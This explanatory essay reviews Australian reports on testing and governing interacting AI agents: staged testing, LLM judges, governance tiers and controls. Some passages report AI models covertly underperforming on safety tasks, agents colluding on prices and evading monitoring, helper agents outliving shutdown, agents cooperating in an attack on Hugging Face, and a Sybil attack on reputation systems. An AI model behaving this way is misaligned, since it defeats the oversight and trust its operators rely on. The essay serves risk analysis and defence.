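To expose the chart error, the manufacturer would first give the forecasting agent many different charts and count its mistakes. It would then put the false figure of 105K into an isolated copy of the whole system and add up the cost of the extra materials, overtime and transport. In the same run, it would check whether the procurement agent flags the sudden jump and whether the logistics agent checks the volume against what the factory can produce. Finally, it would show the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the chart.

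Reid and colleagues recommend testing the forecasting agent by giving it the same figure in several formats, such as "105K" and "105,000". All their examples are ways of writing 105,000, and none resembles 10.5K, the figure the agent misread by dropping the decimal point. An agent could pass this test and still make the original mistake, which is a failure of content validity. The varied charts would catch the mistake only if someone thought to include labels with decimals.

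Reid and colleagues also describe the harm caused by the injected error as a measure of the system's "consequential validity". But that term concerns the consequences of relying on a test. The harm an error causes is its severity, which they otherwise leave the reader to assess. The measurement is still useful, and a company should probably make it early because it shows which failures deserve the most testing.

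### From simulation to live use

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing. In *simulation*, real agents act in a simplified virtual environment. In a *sandbox*, they face realistic conditions but remain cut off from the outside world. In a *pilot*, they do a small amount of real work under close supervision, and monitoring continues in *full deployment*. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the company should find out why before it goes further. Pilots can be misleading because the extra supervisors may quietly fix coordination problems that would reappear once they leave.

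Analysis before deployment relies mostly on simulation. Agents react to earlier events, so a problem may appear only after many exchanges, and asking each agent a few questions would miss it. The simulated agents should have the same models, instructions and tools as the ones the company plans to use. Even a small change of wording can alter how a group behaves, so Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a new prompt or tool as a different agent. They also advise running each simulation many times, since the same starting point can lead to different results.

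Failure rates mean little without a baseline. If four agents get 8% of orders wrong, the company should know how often one agent would get them wrong, and how often its staff do. If one agent does just as well, the company can avoid most of the failures in this section by using only one. Recording the rate at launch also lets the company notice if the agents later get worse.

Rare failures may never show up in ordinary runs, no matter how many are done. In *red teaming*, testers deliberately disrupt the system, for instance by adding a faulty agent, withholding information from one agent or cutting off a tool halfway through a task. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping red teams independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet and little reason to look for problems.

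This testing produces more text than people can read, so companies often use an *LLM judge*, a separate language model that searches the logs for failures such as unanswered questions. Reid and colleagues advise having people label a representative sample of the logs first and checking that the judge's labels match theirs. The company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the judge or the agents' models, tasks or connections to each other.

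A judge model whose grades match people's well overall may still be biased. Kim and colleagues found that when a judge graded other models against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A company that compares several models should therefore check the judge's grades against people's separately for each model. If the judge and the agents share a blind spot, the logs may show no problem because none of them can detect it.

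### The safety factor

Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest a correction. If a failure occurs at rate *p* in simulation, the company multiplies it by a safety factor *n*:

$$\text{estimated deployment rate} = p \times n$$

They recommend a small *n* for a well-tested simulation of a limited system and a large *n* for a complex environment. If a company saw 4 failures in 200 runs (2%) and chose *n* = 5, it would expect a failure rate of 10% in deployment.

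If the company sees no failures in 200 runs, however, the estimate is zero whatever the value of *n*, which amounts to claiming perfect safety. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 200 runs without a failure is $(1-p)^{200}$. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/200, or 1.5%, which is the 95% upper bound. Multiplying this bound by 5 gives 7.5%.

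This 7.5% shouldn't be compared directly with the earlier 10%, because the 7.5% is a cautious upper bound and the 10% is a best guess. The upper bound for the earlier result, 4 failures in 200 runs, is about 4.5%, or about 23% after multiplying by 5. A company that uses upper bounds should use them for every result.

The greater weakness is that Reid and colleagues offer no way to derive *n*, so two careful teams could look at the same simulation, choose 2 and 20, and reach opposite decisions about whether to deploy. Also, no multiplier can account for a kind of failure that the simulation leaves out, such as misread charts in a simulation that supplies every figure as text. The staged tests could provide some evidence for choosing *n*. If a failure occurs in 2% of simulated runs and 6% of comparable pilot runs, the company has a reason to use a factor of at least 3 for similar failures in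 that system. Until it has such evidence, the company should record *n* as a guess. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues still describe the gap between tests and deployment as wide.

### Mistakes and deception

Reid and colleagues concentrated on mistakes because they thought most risks to organisations in 2025 came from models that weren't capable enough. They acknowledged that there was little data on real failures, so they had to judge which risks to prioritise. Their judgement was sensible for a company in 2025 whose agents might misread a chart. They also included some checks for deception, such as comparing an agent's messages with the information it had.

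The case for treating deception as a side issue has since weakened. In September 2026, Transformer reported that OpenAI had admitted, in the safety document for its model GPT-6 Astra, that it probably could not catch the model covertly underperforming. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that the model was doing this on safety-related tasks. If Williams is right, an agent may be capable of tasks it performs poorly, and may do worse on other kinds of work than its good results suggest.

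That would be a problem for all four stages, since each relies on agents behaving in later work much as they did in the test. As part of the procedure, Reid and colleagues already recommend rewording agents' instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the group behaves differently, which partly addresses this. A company could also keep the task the same and change its stated purpose, though it would find only the differences it thought to test for.

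## Choosing controls for agents within and between organisations

Testing can show a company how its agents fail, but the company must still decide how to respond, and some of the agents may belong to someone else. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the August 2026 report as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication. In it, Reid and colleagues sort failures and controls by who governs the agents. A company can use this classification step by step. It identifies its system's *governance tier*, lists the conditions that make failures more likely, matches them to particular failures, checks who can apply each control, and then decides whether to deploy the system.

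### Who governs the other agent?

The tier depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Common rules | Reason to trust the other agent | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation sets them | The organisation deployed it | Help-desk agents for staff | The organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations share an agreement | The agreement binds its owner | Buying and selling agents in a marketplace | Each organisation for its own agents, the marketplace for what passes between them |
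| Open | None | None, unless it can prove who is responsible for it | An agent comparing prices across the web | Each organisation for its own agents, nobody for the whole |

One outside agent is enough to change a system's tier. A retailer might build a customer-service system entirely from its own agents and treat it as singular. If a customer sends an AI agent to use the chat window, the system includes an agent the retailer doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues warn about overlooking this, but they also write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. That is true only if opening a chat window to the public counts as choosing, and many retailers wouldn't think it does. It is safer to assume that any public channel belongs to the open tier.

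The next step is to list the *risk factors*, which are conditions that make a failure more likely without being failures themselves. For example, agents that exchange free text are more likely to misunderstand one another, and agents built on the same model are more likely to make the same error. A company usually knows whether its design has these risk factors long before it knows how the system will fail.

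Controls come in four kinds. For the office whose payroll agent read "03/04" as 4 March, they might be:

| Kind | Purpose | For the start date |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop a risk factor from causing a failure | Replace free text with a date field |
| Recovery | Detect a failure and limit the harm | Allow two days to cancel a first salary payment |
| Assurance | Check that other controls work | Submit ambiguous dates and see whether the software rejects them |
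| Foundational | Supply what other controls depend on | Log which agent sent and read each date |

The office needs a mixture of controls. If it relies on the date field alone, it can't stop the payment when someone types the wrong date, and without a log it may struggle to find out what went wrong.

Reid and colleagues also describe four management practices that become harder when several agents are involved: evaluation, attribution, authorisation and oversight. Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, and the staged tests in the 2025 report are a way to do this.

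*Attribution* means working out which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused an outcome. Better logs help when the record is incomplete, but they help less when many reasonable actions combine to cause harm, because there may be no decisive step. Before anything goes wrong, the company should therefore name someone accountable for the whole process.

*Authorisation* means making sure each agent acts within the powers someone gave it. If an HR agent has no access to bank details, it might ask the finance agent for them, and the finance agent might treat the request as approved. The finance agent should check the HR agent's authority when the request arrives. Shutting down an agent can leave helper agents it started still running, so the shutdown signal should reach them too, and each should have a time limit in case the signal fails to.

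### Booking a flight with a structured handoff

*Oversight*, the remaining practice, is easier when agents exchange messages that people and software can check. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a Sydney conference the following week and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes a booking agent an accurate summary that omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the contractor is an executive leaving from head office, as the company's travellers usually are, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

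With a *structured handoff*, the chatbot has to complete a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two fields are empty, so the booking stops until the chatbot has asked the contractor for the details, which would otherwise have been assumed without anyone noticing.

A complete form can still be wrong. If the chatbot enters head office as the departure point just to fill the field, the booking goes through as before. The company could reduce this risk by requiring the chatbot to record where each value came from. In forms sent between companies, "deadline" might mean the dispatch date to a seller and the delivery date to a buyer, so the companies have to agree on definitions as well as fields.

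Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs among the most valuable controls inside an organisation. They cite GitHub's engineers, who blamed failures between agents on missing structure rather than weak models. That experience is useful, but a company can't tell from it what share of its own failures structured handoffs would prevent.

### How many decisions can a person review?

The company could instead ask a manager to approve every booking. This works for ten bookings a day, but at 400 in an eight-hour day, the manager has 72 seconds for each, without a break. Reviewers in this position start to trust the system too much, grow tired and approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. The approval records still look complete, so the company may not notice.

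Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload according to how risky the decisions are. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they overrule the agents. When the workload passes the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automatic rules can approve cheap, reversible actions, leaving reviewers more time for expensive or unfamiliar ones. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent and undo its work.

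The company can plant errors among the requests to find out whether reviewers are really checking them. Suppose it plants 20 faulty bookings and reviewers catch 14 at their normal workload, but catch 19 of 20 similar ones when they have plenty of time. The difference suggests workload is the problem. If they caught 14 both times, they would probably need better information rather than more time. With a sample of only 20, though, catching 14 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

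### A spending limit that changes during a negotiation

Mistakes become harder to reverse once a second organisation is involved. In another of the 2026 report's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the manager responsible realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permissions system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

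Inside one company, the manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have set aside or shipped the stock, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

The buyer could have prevented this by having the agent check its limit again, or ask the manager, just before committing. The marketplace could also require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format, and could give their owners a cooling-off period. Rechecking the limit should probably come first, because it takes little effort and the buyer can do it without anyone else's agreement. A cooling-off period would catch more kinds of mistake, but sellers would have to hold stock for deals that might fall through.

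In a related proposal, *Australia's AI plan needs an authority test for agents* (On Line Opinion, 2026), Gleb Tsipursky argues that government agents' elevated access should expire and that their high-consequence actions should need fresh approval. If the $20,000 limit had expired after a day, the purchasing agent would have had to request a new one and received the corrected figure. But limits that expire quickly also interrupt long negotiations in which nothing has gone wrong.

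### Shared resources and matching prices

Agents can also cause harm when each one does its job properly. Suppose several teams' agents share a daily allowance of credits for an online service. Each agent does better by using as many credits as it needs, so the allowance runs out early and all of them stall, including those that used little.

Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and others, in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. These 2024 simulations can't show how current agents would manage a real resource, but companies do have an incentive to overuse one. A company that tells its own agents to hold back may only leave more for other companies' agents. Whoever runs the shared resource therefore has to set quotas, charge for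 use or slow down the heaviest users.

Prices can rise in a similar way. If a selling agent sees that rivals match every price cut and follow most price rises, it may learn that raising prices is profitable. Several such agents can settle above the competitive price without exchanging messages. Agents built on language models have done this in simulated markets. The real-world evidence that Reid and colleagues cite comes from older pricing software, which German petrol stations adopted before such agents existed. Their margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. Neither finding shows language-model agents raising prices together in a real market, but marketplace operators have good reason to watch for it.

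The sellers profit from the higher prices and have little reason to stop their own agents, so the marketplace has to require monitoring and suspend agents that appear to be colluding. In the report's example, monitoring price patterns reveals the collusion if the agents' reasoning logs do not. This seems optimistic, because honest competitors also raise prices together when their costs go up. The marketplace would have to compare prices with costs before suspending anyone. It also shouldn't rely only on reading messages, since agents might communicate covertly or behave differently under monitoring.

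### Dealing with strangers

In open environments, no marketplace sets the rules. One way a company can respond is to restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools. A shop's agent that can only answer questions from the product catalogue can't be tricked into paying a refund, but it also can't help a customer with an unusual problem.

Alternatively, the company can give its agent broad powers but let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The agent must find such agents, verify that they meet the standards, and communicate through infrastructure that both sides trust. Reid and colleagues call this *polycentric governance* because it relies on several independent authorities instead of a central one. An early example is Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets merchants and banks see that an agent rather than the cardholder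 made a purchase. Most of the other infrastructure is still immature, so for now tight restriction is the only one of the two responses a company can carry out by itself.

Reputation scores show why the voluntary approach is difficult. Suppose an agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good experiences with the fourth. Another agent sees what seem to be three satisfied customers and decides to trust the fourth identity. This is a *Sybil attack*, and it works on any system that treats the number of endorsements as a sign of quality.

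If the system links every identity to a verified person or organisation, it can count all of one owner's endorsements as one, or ignore them when the owner is endorsing itself. This makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out, since a cheat could pay other people for endorsements or take over their agents.

Security researchers found over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The number of accounts on such a network is therefore a very poor guide to the number of independent people behind them. Reid and colleagues treat the ratio as some evidence of fabricated identities, but one person can run many agents openly, so it doesn't show how many were meant to deceive.

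Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. An AI company can vouch for agents on its own platform but gains little by vouching for anyone else's, and people who run open-source agents on their own computers have no similar company to vouch for them. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automatic security certificates. Issuing credentials to agents would be harder, because a useful credential would identify who is responsible for the agent, while Let's Encrypt only has to check that someone controls a web address. The issuer would also need a way to tell everyone when a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce that problem but don't suit long-running agents well.

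### How far the framework helps

As of mid-2026, the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted had seldom connected agents on purpose. They mostly gave staff agents whose work a person or program could check, such as coding assistants, or gave customers access to tightly restricted agents. More ambitious systems often stalled because risk assessors wouldn't approve an agent whose possible actions nobody could list in advance. Consumers face no such approval process, so a company may encounter other people's agents well before it connects its own.

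The situation could also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that models will learn in training to start and coordinate copies of themselves, because working in parallel makes them faster and more accurate. Anthropic has already given 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find software vulnerabilities and review one another's findings. AI labs aren't typical businesses, but other businesses buy their products and may come to use agents in similar ways.

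Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed at scale the most speculative risks, such as agents taking control of the registries and reputation systems they depend on. They include these risks because early choices about infrastructure may be hard to reverse. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents makes uninstructed cooperation look much less speculative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that one agent, in its reasoning, gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But these were OpenAI's own agents, in the tier where one organisation has the most control. A company can therefore use the tier to identify who can act, but shouldn't use it to measure danger.

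A company that has found its tier still gets little help in choosing between controls. Apart from praising structured handoffs and making a few similar remarks, Reid and colleagues don't rank controls by cost or effect. They argue that the right choice depends on how much harm a failure would do and what each control would cost in a particular business. This is reasonable, but a company can do the ranking itself. Suppose 3% of 1,000 bookings a year go wrong, at $600 each, costing $18,000 in total. A form that costs $5,000 and prevents 80% of the errors would avoid $14,400 in losses. Human review at $15 a booking would cost $15,000 and, if it catches 90% of the errors, avoid $16,200. Either is worthwhile alone, but once the form is in place, review would avoid only another $3,240 for the same $15,000. The value of each control depends on which others are in use, so a list of controls can't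 show it. The calculation is little use for rare disasters, because nobody knows their probability.

Reid and colleagues show where coordination fails but leave the policy remedy to regulators and legal scholars. They do come close to a recommendation on identity, suggesting that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise a solution.

Their report also does not replace guidance on single agents, for which they refer readers to other sources, including the framework for agentic AI that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026. They borrow some of its controls, such as managing agents' access through the same systems that manage employees' access. It makes sense for a company to start with guidance like Singapore's and turn to the tiers when its agents begin to affect one another.

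The Australian government has begun to turn the report into simpler advice. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), written for the National AI Centre, reduces the report to three steps: evaluate agents together, agree on rules with other organisations before agents interact, and assume that anonymous agents may attack. Solomon also promises further guidance. The steps are easy to follow, but a business would still need the full report to learn which controls it can apply alone.

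Ranking controls by how well they work would require data on real failures, which companies rarely publish, partly to protect their reputations. In November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting cyber incidents that involve agents, but don't yet require anyone to report them.
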